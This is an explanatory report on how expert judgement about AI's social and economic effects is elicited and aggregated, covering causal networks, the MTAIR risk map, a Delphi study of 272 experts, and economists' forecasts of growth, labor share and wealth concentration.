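A Bayesian network also consists of factors and arrows, but each factor has a table with its probability for every combination of its direct causes. The network therefore produces probability forecasts, which researchers can later score. The chain from office software to labor's share to school spending in the discussion of mixed panels was a small example.

Researchers first elicit the arrows in each expert's causal network. It helps to ask whether one fact would still matter if the expert already knew another. Nora would say that once she knows workers' bargaining power, she learns nothing more about political influence from news about automation, so her network needs no direct arrow between automation and political influence. Paul would say that the news still matters, so his network needs that arrow.

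The tables can become very large, because a factor with *n* yes-or-no causes needs 2ⁿ probabilities. Grouping the causes can reduce this number. Six causes need 64 probabilities, but if three of them act through economic pressure and three through political pressure, the expert needs to give only 8 + 8 + 4 = 20.

Another shortcut, called noisy-OR, assumes that each cause can produce the effect on its own and that the causes work independently. The expert gives the chance *pᵢ* that each cause would produce the effect, and the chance *p₀* that it would happen without any of them. With all of the causes present, the probability is

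1 − (1 − *p₀*) × (1 − *p₁*) × (1 − *p₂*) × …

Suppose an expert gives a 5 percent chance that voters will lose most of their influence for reasons other than the three listed. She gives weaker unions a 30 percent chance of causing this loss, a state that no longer needs workers' taxes 40 percent, and AI propaganda 20 percent. If the causes act independently, the probability of the loss when all three are present is 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 68 percent. This method takes four questions instead of the eight needed to ask about every combination of causes. With ten causes, it takes 11 instead of 1,024. The researcher should also ask her directly for the probability when all three causes are present. If she says 90 percent, she thinks the causes reinforce each other, and the method is unsuitable.

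Bayesian networks can't contain loops. If Nora thinks bargaining power affects politics and a colleague thinks politics affects bargaining power, merging their arrows produces a loop. To remove it, the researcher has to include each factor several times, once for each date, as in the school-spending chain.

It is disputed whether these small questions lead to a better final answer. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* describes a method that splits the risk of cyberattacks into steps and asks experts about those steps. One reader objected that asking cybersecurity experts directly for the yearly damage would probably be more accurate. Krys replied for the team that the detailed model had worked better for eliciting judgements in its workshops. He treated whether the small estimates can be combined reliably as a separate question. The team's experience doesn't settle that question, because errors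 in the small estimates can add up.

### Modeling Transformative AI Risks

The fullest attempt to build such a model for AI is *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (Clarke et al., 2022), which expanded Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk. Using the literature and discussions with experts, the project mapped arguments from analogy, the paths to high-level machine intelligence, how suddenly its abilities might grow, whether trained systems develop goals of their own, what safety research could achieve, and how things could go wrong. The possible failures include a gradual loss of control in which nobody seizes power.

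The team planned to ask experts whether the structure was right, then elicit probabilities that software would combine into the chances of different outcomes. But it first had to find out whether experts meant the same things by the same words. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* describes how the team adapted pile sorting, a method from anthropology. The expert gets cards with AI safety terms, groups them in any way that seems useful, and explains the choices while an interviewer asks questions. Experts can add cards, or copy one that belongs in two groups.

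At that stage, the team had tried the method only internally and had not found a way to summarize the results except in long qualitative discussions. The 2022 report presents the map and a first software version that can take probabilities. It therefore shows how the arguments fit together but is not a panel forecast.

The map would also need major additions to cover gradual disempowerment. Most of its inputs are technical, and it has no loops through which economic and political losses could reinforce each other. Its arrows, like conditional forecasts, show how learning about one thing should change one's estimate of another, but they don't necessarily show what causes what.

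### How much work it takes

Little published work from 2025 or 2026 elicits causal maps of AI's social effects directly from experts. One likely reason is that making these maps takes a lot of work. A map with 20 factors has 380 possible arrows, and considering each for 30 seconds would take more than three hours. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a thesis on automating the MTAIR approach, notes that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent months building a single model of AI risk by hand.

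Language models can produce a first draft much faster. *The Agentic Leash* (2026) used one to turn a newspaper article about AI by Henry Kissinger and colleagues into a fuzzy cognitive map with 15 factors. Experts may find it easier to correct a draft than to start from nothing, but the draft also anchors their judgment. If the article doesn't mention a causal link, the map won't include it, and an expert who checks only the arrows already drawn may not notice.

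People may also think in different basic concepts. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes one person who thinks in terms of "institutional competence" and another who judges the government's effectiveness separately for each crisis. The post suggests that each person forecast using the other's diagram as well as their own. That doubles the work, but it shows whether they disagree about the numbers or about how to group things into concepts.

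### Reasons that did not drive the estimate

All of these methods depend on experts knowing why they hold their beliefs. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. A forecaster may likewise base a forecast on a trend or a colleague's number and then write a respectable argument for it. Prizes for good rationales, which the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel awards with the help of human and language-model judges, may encourage forecasters to do this.

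A researcher can test a stated reason by asking what the forecast would be if the reason were false. If Nora still expects the same loss of political influence when told to assume that unions keep their present strength, then bargaining power was not behind her forecast, or she has another reason she hasn't mentioned. It also helps to compare the answer a map or network implies with the expert's direct forecast. In an example from the post on conditional forecasting, someone first gives a statement a 10 percent chance, then considers one related event and gives answers that imply 13 percent. As with incoherent conditional forecasts, the researcher should ask which answer to change, because the diagram may leave out something the expert knows.

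## What did a Delphi study of 272 experts find about AI risks?

Governments have to compare AI risks. They may need to decide, for example, whether people's growing dependence on AI deserves as much attention as AI-assisted cyberattacks. In late 2025, Alexander Saeri, Michael Noetel and colleagues asked 272 experts to judge 24 AI risks on a common scale. The research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland led the study, which came out in June 2026.

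The list came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories. Gradual disempowerment has no category of its own, but parts of it fall under power centralization, inequality and unemployment, the devaluation of human effort, overreliance on AI, and loss of human agency, which covers people handing key decisions to AI and losing control over their lives. Experts who worried mainly about how these risks reinforce each other could say so only in the comments. One expert imagined people delegating more and more decisions to the tools of two AI companies, which would weaken people's judgement and increase the companies' influence.

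### Who took part

The researchers recruited experts by emailing people from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, asking participants to nominate colleagues, posting a self-nomination form online, and approaching professional networks. They could track responses only for the database emails and the nominations, where 163 of 826 invited people completed the survey. As many as 109 of the 272 experts may therefore have come through the form and the networks.

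Experts qualified if they had either at least two years in a relevant role (for example at an AI lab, a think tank or a government AI agency) or at least three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. Most (228) met both criteria. The experts came from 37 countries, but 79 percent of those with a recorded region were from North America or Europe and only two were from Africa. Nine worked for leading AI companies.

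Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they said they had relevant knowledge, which kept out people who would have been guessing. On average they claimed knowledge of more than eight of the 24 risks, and the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Noetel and colleagues concede that experts may be especially worried about their own field, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts.

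The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79 percent) completed all of them. Anyone who rated eight risks had to give 80 numbers for severity and another 224 for how vulnerable or responsible various groups and industries are.

### One scale for every kind of harm

For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm. According to MIT FutureTech's heatmap of the results, the points represent how likely each level is to occur over the next five years, "assuming Business as Usual". In that scenario, organizations and governments keep their existing practices and add no measures specific to AI. The experts then did the same for a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations", in which organizations and governments make cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

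The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
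| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

An expert who assigns 5, 15, 35, 30 and 15 points to the five severity levels is estimating a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Her mean severity is 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.35. The researchers averaged each figure across all the experts who rated the risk.

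### Results for slow and sudden risks

The table shows the average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deception or weapons design. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems. The first figure for environmental harm and the second figure for false information come from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*.

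| Risk | Raters | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 17% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | Over 10% | 11% |

Power centralization ranked fourth in mean severity, at 3.47 against 3.49 for each of the top three. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the probability of catastrophe were 12.1 to 24.8 percent for power centralization and 15.1 to 27.5 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, so the order of the two could easily be due to chance. Overreliance ranked 20th. With mitigation, the experts gave overreliance and loss of human agency each a 5 to 10 percent probability of catastrophe. One expert on human agency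 gave 10 percent without mitigation and 5 percent with it, and cited gradual disempowerment as a reason, saying that cheap controls seldom address it.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without mitigation. These risks aren't independent, since an AI race could make many of them worse at once. If they were independent, and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. If the catastrophes all happened in the same few futures, the overall chance could be as low as 21.5 percent, the highest estimate for any single risk. Noetel and colleagues did not ask the experts about the combined chance and warn against inferring a high one.

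Mitigation lowered the estimated severity of every risk. It cut the estimated chance of catastrophe by almost 60 percent for competitive dynamics, a little over 40 percent for weapons and dangerous capabilities, and just under 40 percent for power centralization. One expert said that pragmatic measures "target safety, not competition", while antitrust law moves slowly. Another thought that only an intervention "of unprecedented scale" could reverse the concentration of the stock market in a few AI companies. Noetel and colleagues, citing Kulveit and colleagues' work on disempowerment, similarly argue that safeguards built into AI models can't change who owns the models or who still needs human labor.

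These differences are rough because the researchers deliberately left the measures vague. They feared that details such as a specific budget would anchor the answers, but they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. Habit may also explain some of the reduction. One panelist noticed that their own answers had shifted by about five points and wondered how much bias had influenced such round numbers.

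### What counts as a catastrophe

On average, the experts estimated an 18 percent chance of catastrophe from power centralization and a 21 percent chance from weapons and cyberattacks. These similar figures don't necessarily mean the risks are similarly dangerous, because a million deaths, a $100 billion loss and the global collapse of democracy all count as catastrophic, and it's unclear from the averages which of these the experts had in mind.

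Slow harms often reach the financial threshold most easily. Two experts gave examples that don't require citizens to lose any influence over their government. One pointed out that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would be $100 billion, which would count as a catastrophe even if society as a whole were flourishing. The other judged "severe" harm from power centralization by the money investors would lose if large AI companies drove promising startups out of business.

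A slow harm can also cross the threshold by adding up over time. An expert on fraud treated losses of $20 billion a year as catastrophic, which makes sense if five years of losses are counted together, and thought AI scams already cost more than that. If losses are counted this way, a catastrophe is almost certain even if the scams get no worse. Someone rating weapons, by contrast, may have pictured a single terrible attack.

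Experts also had to decide what to compare the harm with. One asked whether to count all the harm in which AI plays a part or only the harm that would not have happened without it. The example was a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, which delays their transplants. If those patients would otherwise have had no test, it is unclear how much harm the formula does. The same problem affects job losses, because some of the people AI replaces would have lost their jobs anyway.

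The scale can also make slow risks look too small. Noetel and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might be as bad as 100 million deaths, although the scale equates it with one million. The 18 percent for power centralization may therefore include outcomes both far milder and far worse than a deadly attack. They also acknowledge that experts may find security disasters easier to picture on this scale than gradual social and economic change, which could have distorted the estimates.

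The survey has no severity level for financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The threshold for catastrophe was originally $10 billion, but six experts who tested the survey found that too low. The researchers raised it to $100 billion and left the gap because a sixth level would have made the task harder. One participant asked which level to choose for a loss in that range.

A follow-up could avoid many of these problems by asking about each kind of harm separately. For power centralization, one question could ask for the chance that a given number of democracies will become authoritarian, and another could ask how much income workers will lose. The answers would no longer fit into one ranking, but readers would know what each number meant.

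The ambiguity also weakens one of the study's main conclusions. Noetel and colleagues argue that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years would be "intolerable" under many risk-management frameworks, and cite safety guidelines for American dams. That comparison fits an attack that kills a million people better than it fits $100 billion in lost wages. They also describe 10 percent as only a reference level, which some risks might cross if the wording of the scale changed slightly. The headline of the team's own summary, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, omits this caution and states that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10 percent probability.

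### A short horizon for slow harms

The researchers chose a five-year period because they thought 10 to 15 years would add a lot of uncertainty without making the results more useful. For a slow risk, this choice can hide most of the danger. An expert who sees a 2 percent chance that people will lose control of their institutions by 2030, and a 40 percent chance by 2050, can report only the 2 percent.

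Some comments suggest that this mattered. One expert chose loss of human agency as a top concern because the best opportunities to prevent the worst outcomes might all fall within the next five years, even if the outcomes come later. Experts could have reported such a danger if they had been asked about *triggering* a change by 2030, as in the climate study.

All 272 experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8 percent, followed by power centralization with 23.5 percent. Overreliance came eighth, 12 places higher than in the severity ranking. One expert described it as an erosion of judgement that "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". Such a process could be very worrying without causing a million deaths by 2030. The two rankings also come from different groups, since only 111 people rated the severity of overreliance.

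### Why tournament forecasts are lower

Noetel and colleagues compare their results with tournament forecasts that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. Even the highest of these is about one-fiftieth of the Delphi panel's figure for power centralization. They attribute the gap mainly to the tournaments' much higher threshold for a catastrophe, about 800 million deaths instead of one million. The Delphi also counted financial losses and harm to democracy.

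The gap is probably wider because tournament reports usually give medians, while the Delphi study gives means. If 64 of the 80 experts on power centralization had answered 5 percent and the other 16 had answered 70 percent, the mean would be 18 percent and the median 5 percent. This split is invented, but the study did find that experts disagreed sharply about how many points to put on catastrophe, so it matters whether most of them gave about 18 percent or a minority gave far more.

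The results also depend on who was asked. The panelists were risk specialists with no proven record as forecasters, and such specialists gave higher figures than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Noetel and colleagues describe the figures as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, but consider them broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", citing a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That standard is loose, because 18 percent is within an order of magnitude of any probability above about 2 percent.

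### How answers changed between rounds

Between rounds, the experts could see charts of the group's answers, the anonymous comments, and summaries the researchers had prepared with help from language models. The data are public, but the supplement has no table comparing the rounds, so readers can't see from it how far the panel converged.

In the published comments, some experts report changing their ratings and others report keeping them. After reading other people's reasons, one expert decided that cutting corners on safety could lead to quite severe harm, and changed their severity scores for competitive dynamics. Another raised their rating of schools' vulnerability to groups of interacting AI systems from "minimal" to "high". An expert on overreliance also raised several ratings, but did so because they disagreed with the group and thought it was underestimating the danger. An expert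 on environmental harm kept their second-round answer, and one on misinformation wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating".

Most of the changes described in these comments are increases. The researchers selected the comments for being clear, concrete and representative, so the comments can't show whether the panel as a whole became more worried. They do show that some experts responded to arguments and that others felt free to disagree.

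Two features of the survey may have limited how much the experts changed their answers. To save time, the software filled in each expert's earlier answers, so the easiest choice was to leave them unchanged. The experts may also have had only one chance to revise their severity ratings after seeing the group's. The supplement's example of severity feedback comes only from the third round, while its example of vulnerability feedback covers the second and third rounds.

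### Where the panel agreed

The researchers defined consensus only for the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, which used a scale from 1 to 5. Consensus required at least 90 percent of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60 percent to match it exactly. The researchers set no such rule for severity, so the chances of catastrophe are averages, not consensus estimates.

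The supplement gives the second threshold as 50 percent instead of 60, so an item with 56 percent of answers on the median could count as a consensus only under the supplement's version of the rule.

The panel reached consensus on 81 percent of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" (5), but on only 14 percent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable" (3). Noetel and colleagues conclude that experts agree most at the extremes. Part of the gap comes from the consensus rule. The median can be 5 only if more than half of the panel answers 5, so such items always meet the 50 percent condition, but a median of 3 can come from answers spread across the scale.

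Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that a key aim was to learn "who needs to do what differently". The experts considered AI users and the public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, and agreed that users were extremely vulnerable to power centralization. They assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

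Some experts disagreed about who is responsible for the slow harms. One argued that chatbot makers are no more responsible for unemployed call center workers than solar panel makers are for unemployed coal miners, and that the responsibility lies with the companies that replace their staff. For loss of human agency, one expert moved developers up to "primarily responsible" because their design choices determine how much autonomy people keep, while another held users primarily responsible for what they delegate. Noetel and colleagues note that better evidence could settle many disputes about who is vulnerable, but that disputes about responsibility are largely about values.

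## What do economists expect AI to do to work, wages and growth?

The Delphi study combined inequality and unemployment into just one of its 24 risks, which experts rated on the same scale as weapons. Economists have answered narrower questions about jobs, pay and growth, mostly in short opinion polls, though one recent survey asked for detailed numerical forecasts.

### Polls of prominent economists

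The Clark Center at the University of Chicago, formerly the Initiative on Global Markets, regularly polls over 80 economists in the United States and Europe. They agree or disagree with a statement, or say that they are uncertain, then rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a comment. Many statements predict a "substantial" effect. Since 2022, "substantial" has meant large enough to matter for the behavior involved, according to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*.

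The Clark Center weights each economist's vote by their confidence. In its US poll *Robots*, from February 2014, Daron Acemoglu and Alan Auerbach agreed with a statement about automation, with confidence ratings of 9 and 5. Joseph Altonji and David Autor strongly agreed, with ratings of 9 and 8. Weighting raises the "strongly agree" share of these four votes from 50 percent to (9 + 8) ÷ 31 ≈ 55 percent.

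More than three-quarters of the panel agreed that "advancing automation has not historically reduced employment in the United States", according to the Washington Examiner's *Economists*. A third agreed that information technology and automation were a central reason why median wages had stagnated for a decade, which was the most common answer. Autor commented on the first statement that automation had reduced employment temporarily. Whether such a reduction lasts two years or thirty matters to anyone studying slow change.

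In September 2017, the Clark Center's *Robots and Artificial Intelligence* put two statements to the US and European panels. The first was that, holding "labor market institutions and job training fixed", robots and AI would substantially increase long-term unemployment in advanced countries. An economist who expects governments to retrain displaced workers could therefore agree and still expect little extra unemployment. The second was that the benefits would be large enough to compensate the workers who lost out, and an economist could agree with that without expecting anyone to compensate them. The Economic Society of Australia's *National Economic Panel* later put both statements to Australian economists, with "advanced countries" changed to Australia.

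The Clark Center has also asked whether adopting AI will substantially raise unemployment or income growth per person in the United States and Western Europe over ten years. Karger and colleagues report that most US panelists were uncertain about the size of the effects but agreed that AI would raise productivity. Franklin Allen of Imperial College London commented that AI makes mistakes, so people have to check its results.

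The latest US poll dates from May 2026. The Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* gives the weighted results for three statements about the next ten years:

- **AI will substantially increase unemployment in advanced countries:** 9 percent agreed, 25 percent disagreed and almost two-thirds were uncertain.
- **AI will reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers:** 51 percent agreed, 13 percent disagreed and 36 percent were uncertain.
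- **AI will make the returns to education substantially more uncertain:** 69 percent agreed.

The 2026 statement on unemployment, unlike the one from 2017, doesn't hold policy fixed. An economist could disagree with it because they expect AI to destroy few jobs, or because they expect governments to respond well, so comparing the two polls would not show how opinion about AI itself has changed.

### What votes can't show

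Economists who disagree that unemployment will rise substantially may expect it to rise by half a point or to fall. The answer "uncertain" covers an even wider range of views. Eric Maskin of Harvard commented in the 2026 poll that AI would surely destroy many jobs, but that nobody knows yet how many it will create. Acemoglu was uncertain about the earnings of high-skilled workers because he thought they might adapt by taking jobs from low-skilled workers. This is a specific and worrying prediction, but in the totals it looks the same as having no opinion about who will lose.

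The votes also don't show whether an economist who expects little extra unemployment thinks that AI will improve slowly or that even very capable AI will create as many jobs as it destroys.

### A survey with numbers

Karger and colleagues designed their survey to separate these two beliefs. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they invited 4,866 economists and AI professionals. Of the 147 who completed the survey, 121 (one in forty of those invited) met the selection criteria: 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry and 25 in AI policy. The survey took eight hours on average, which probably put many people off even though it paid experts $100 an hour. The team also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

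Forty-three of the economists study growth and technology, and 24 study AI. Only two came from the team's list of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates and everyone on the Clark Center's US panel. The survey and the polls therefore had almost entirely different respondents.

The economists who took part were younger than those on the invitation list and more often European (60 percent compared with 41 percent). Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers by continent and years of experience, which hardly changed the main results. But reweighting can't correct for interest in the subject, and economists willing to spend eight hours on AI's economic effects may expect larger effects than their colleagues do.

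The participants forecast each outcome unconditionally, and then again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. They also gave the probability that each scenario would be the one a later expert panel most often chose as the best description of 2030. On average, the economists gave slow progress 38.6 percent, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14.0 percent. These figures are probabilities, so they are easier to interpret than the 23 percent from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which was a predicted share of votes.

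### What economists expect by 2050

The table shows the economists' median forecasts. Labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and growth is the average yearly rate for 2045 to 2049.

| | Latest figure | Unconditional | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
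| Labor's share of output | 55.5% | 50% | 52% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75% | 73.1% | 80% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $91,864 | $100,000 |

The economists' rapid-progress forecasts combine three conditions, each with a historical parallel from a different period. Labor force participation was last below 60 percent in the early 1970s, the richest tenth held 80 percent of wealth in the late 1930s, and growth averaged about 4 percent a year from 1951 to 1973.

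The forecasts also imply that rapid AI progress would raise average pay. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economy would produce $54.7 trillion in 2050 with rapid progress, compared with $43.7 trillion in the unconditional forecast. Multiplying these figures by labor's share gives workers $24.6 trillion and $21.9 trillion, respectively. Workers would get 13 percent more in total and about 19 percent more each on average, because there would be about 6 percent fewer of them. The median household would gain only 7 percent. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it suggests that the typical economist expects something like what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people get richer while their share of the economy shrinks.

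Labor force participation would fall even if AI had little effect, because the population is aging. To estimate AI's contribution, Karger and colleagues compare the scenarios with rapid and slow AI progress. Participation falls from its February 2026 level of 62 percent by 7 percentage points in the rapid scenario and 2.8 points in the slow one. The difference of 4.2 points is equivalent to about 11 million of today's 270 million adults, which they round to 10 million lost jobs. As they acknowledge, the two scenarios may differ in other ways too, so the difference doesn't isolate AI's causal effect.

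Experts from AI companies and policy organizations expected more extreme changes than the economists did. Assuming rapid progress, they forecast growth of 5.3 percent in 2050, unemployment of 8 percent (the economists said 6) and a labor share of only 40 percent. Although they expected faster growth than the economists did, they put median household income $5,000 lower, at $95,000. Superforecasters were close to the economists on growth (4.0 percent) and labor force participation (54.6 percent), but they expected rapid progress to have little effect on the concentration of wealth. They forecast that the richest tenth would hold 75 percent of wealth with rapid progress and 74.5 percent unconditionally.

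The medians don't show how uncertain the economists were about rapid progress. When Karger and colleagues averaged the economists' probability distributions, the result implied about a one-in-seven chance that labor force participation would be below 45 percent in 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce. For a diffuse risk, this possibility matters at least as much as the median forecast of 55 percent.

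This uncertainty helps explain why many economists sound more alarmed than the medians suggest. In July 2026, over 200 economists, including Acemoglu and 15 other Nobel laureates, signed a statement titled "We Must Act Now". They warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, according to *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026). An economist who gives such a transformation a 10 percent chance could sign the statement and still forecast growth of 2.5 percent. Opinions may also have shifted since Karger and colleagues' survey. In February 2026, economists on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave rapid progress a median probability of 20 percent, twice the median in that survey, though the two groups' economic forecasts were similar.

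People with similar forecasts can support different policies. Karger and colleagues found that 57 percent of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with only 14 percent of the economists. The economists preferred retraining for displaced workers, which 72 percent of them supported. Since the public's forecasts of growth and labor force participation differed only modestly from the economists', the two groups probably disagree mainly about how well such policies work or what they are worth.

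### Do the growth forecasts add up?

The economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61.4 percent chance, yet their median forecast of growth up to 2030 was 2.5 percent a year, barely above the recent average. The numbers for the three scenarios show how both can be true. The median growth forecasts were 2.0 percent with slow progress, 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. Weighting them by the average probabilities gives

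0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5.

The economists' unconditional forecast is therefore roughly what their other answers imply. They consider rapid progress unlikely, and they don't expect it to raise growth by much before 2030. The match is only approximate because the weighted-sum formula applies to means, and these are group medians. For participation in 2050, the same sum gives 57.6 percent, and the unconditional forecast is 58.3 percent. Karger and colleagues also checked each person's answers and invited people to revise any that were inconsistent.

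The surveyed economists' forecast of 2.5 percent annual growth is high compared with other forecasts. Of nine others for 2025 to 2029, from government agencies, international organizations and private companies, eight were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. Two official forecasts for the late 2040s were 1.3 and 1.6 percent, about a point below the economists' forecast. A one-point difference is large if it lasts for decades, because an economy doubles in 28 years at 2.5 percent growth but takes 47 years at 1.5 percent.

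### Why they expect modest growth

The economists most often explained their modest forecasts by saying that new technology takes time to spread. They compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity noticeably because firms had to reorganize around them. One wrote that somebody has to build the power plants and robots first. Others mentioned trade wars, climate change, an aging population, falling immigration, and shortages of chips and data centers. Some thought that rapid AI progress could itself hurt growth by causing social unrest or driving many people out of work.

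These reasons are plausible, but the survey's design may have made respondents more cautious. They saw charts of past growth next to the questions, which Karger and colleagues suggest could have anchored their forecasts. The comparison with electricity also assumes that people will have to do the reorganizing. If AI can plan and carry out much of that work, the lag could be shorter.

With rapid AI progress, the economists expected skilled trade and industrial jobs to fall from 13 to 8 percent of the labor force by 2050, office and professional jobs to stay at about 20 percent, and care and service jobs to grow from 46 to 57 percent. It is surprising that office jobs would hold steady while industrial jobs declined, because today's AI is better at office tasks than at manual ones. But the rapid scenario includes very capable robots, and industrial employment has already been shrinking for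 decades.

The economists also predicted which of 43 occupational groups would grow by 2030. Their predictions bore no visible relation to a widely used measure of how exposed each occupation is to AI. They may expect other forces, such as an aging population, to matter more, or the measure may be flawed. Lichtenberg describes an analysis by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who compared five measures of exposure. Some are based on what people use AI for, and others on estimates of what it could do. Slok found that the measures differ most for the jobs that people consider most at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.

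National averages may also miss early changes. The economists expected unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 to reach 11 percent in 2030 if AI progresses rapidly, which is within its historical range. But economist Erik Brynjolfsson's dashboard, which tracks 4.6 million US workers, already shows employment of people aged 22 to 25 shrinking by more than 4 percent a year in occupations exposed to AI. This decline has little effect on total employment because these workers are a small part of it. It may not show up in youth unemployment either, since some of them may have found jobs in other occupations or gone back to school.

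### The case for explosive growth

No group in the survey forecast growth close to what some economic models produce. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to growth or productivity each year, from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the difference between the lowest and highest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035, more than the world currently produces in ten years.

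The lowest estimate is Acemoglu's. He starts from the finding that AI could help with 20 percent of the tasks in the US economy, and assumes that firms can profitably automate 23 percent of these within ten years. That leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. On those tasks, AI saves 27 percent of labor costs. If labor makes up about 57 percent of total costs, the gain in productivity over ten years is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 percent.

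The argument for explosive growth is that AI could remove a limit on ordinary growth. A firm that doubles its machines but not its workers usually less than doubles its output, and firms can't manufacture more workers. If AI can do the workers' jobs, firms can expand labor and machines together, then use the extra output to build still more machines. AI could also do research that makes each new generation of machines more productive, so growth would keep accelerating.

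Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research organization Epoch AI built these ideas into a model called GATE. With its default settings, the world economy is growing by 30 percent a year by 2035, doubling about every 2.6 years. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh have a similar model in which machines can do every task within 20 years. In that model, growth reaches 18 percent a year and wages fall by about 85 percent. Wages stay high as long as some tasks still need people, because labor is then scarce. Once machines can do nearly everything, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than a machine would cost.

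These results depend on automation being almost complete. If some necessary work, such as caring for children or approving new drugs, still needs people, it becomes a growing share of the economy and limits growth in the rest. Supporters of the explosive-growth argument reply that sufficiently capable AI would leave no such work. Even then, people might insist on having a human judge or nurse. Cunningham quotes Erdil as saying that he doesn't expect 30 percent growth in the United States over the next ten years, so the model's output is not its author's forecast.

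### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's explanation for the wide range of estimates: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, Acemoglu and Erdil would make similar forecasts if they expected the same AI. Karger and colleagues conclude the opposite. They combined the economists' forecasts into one distribution and split its variance into four parts. They only had enough detail to separate rapid progress from everything else, so they treated slow and moderate progress as one scenario.

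Two invented forecasters illustrate the method. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent if it happens and 2.4 percent if it doesn't. The table compares this pair with the real economists.

| Source of variance | A and B | Economists: growth, 2030 | Economists: participation, 2050 |
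|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the economy within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy within a scenario | 3% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The last row shows how disagreement about AI progress enters the calculation. Taken together, A and B expect average growth of 7.6 percent with rapid progress and 2.24 percent without it, a gap of 5.36 points. Their probabilities of rapid progress each differ by 0.15 from their average of 0.25. Disagreement about AI progress therefore contributes 5.36² × 0.15² ≈ 0.65 to a total variance of 6.05, or 11 percent.

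For the real economists, both factors are much smaller. Rapid progress raises their growth forecasts by only about a percentage point, and the middle half of them put its probability between 6.7 and 20 percent. Disagreement about AI's effects accounts for about fifty times as much of the variance in the growth forecasts as disagreement about its progress. But most of the variance arises because each economist is very unsure what will happen to the economy even within a given scenario.

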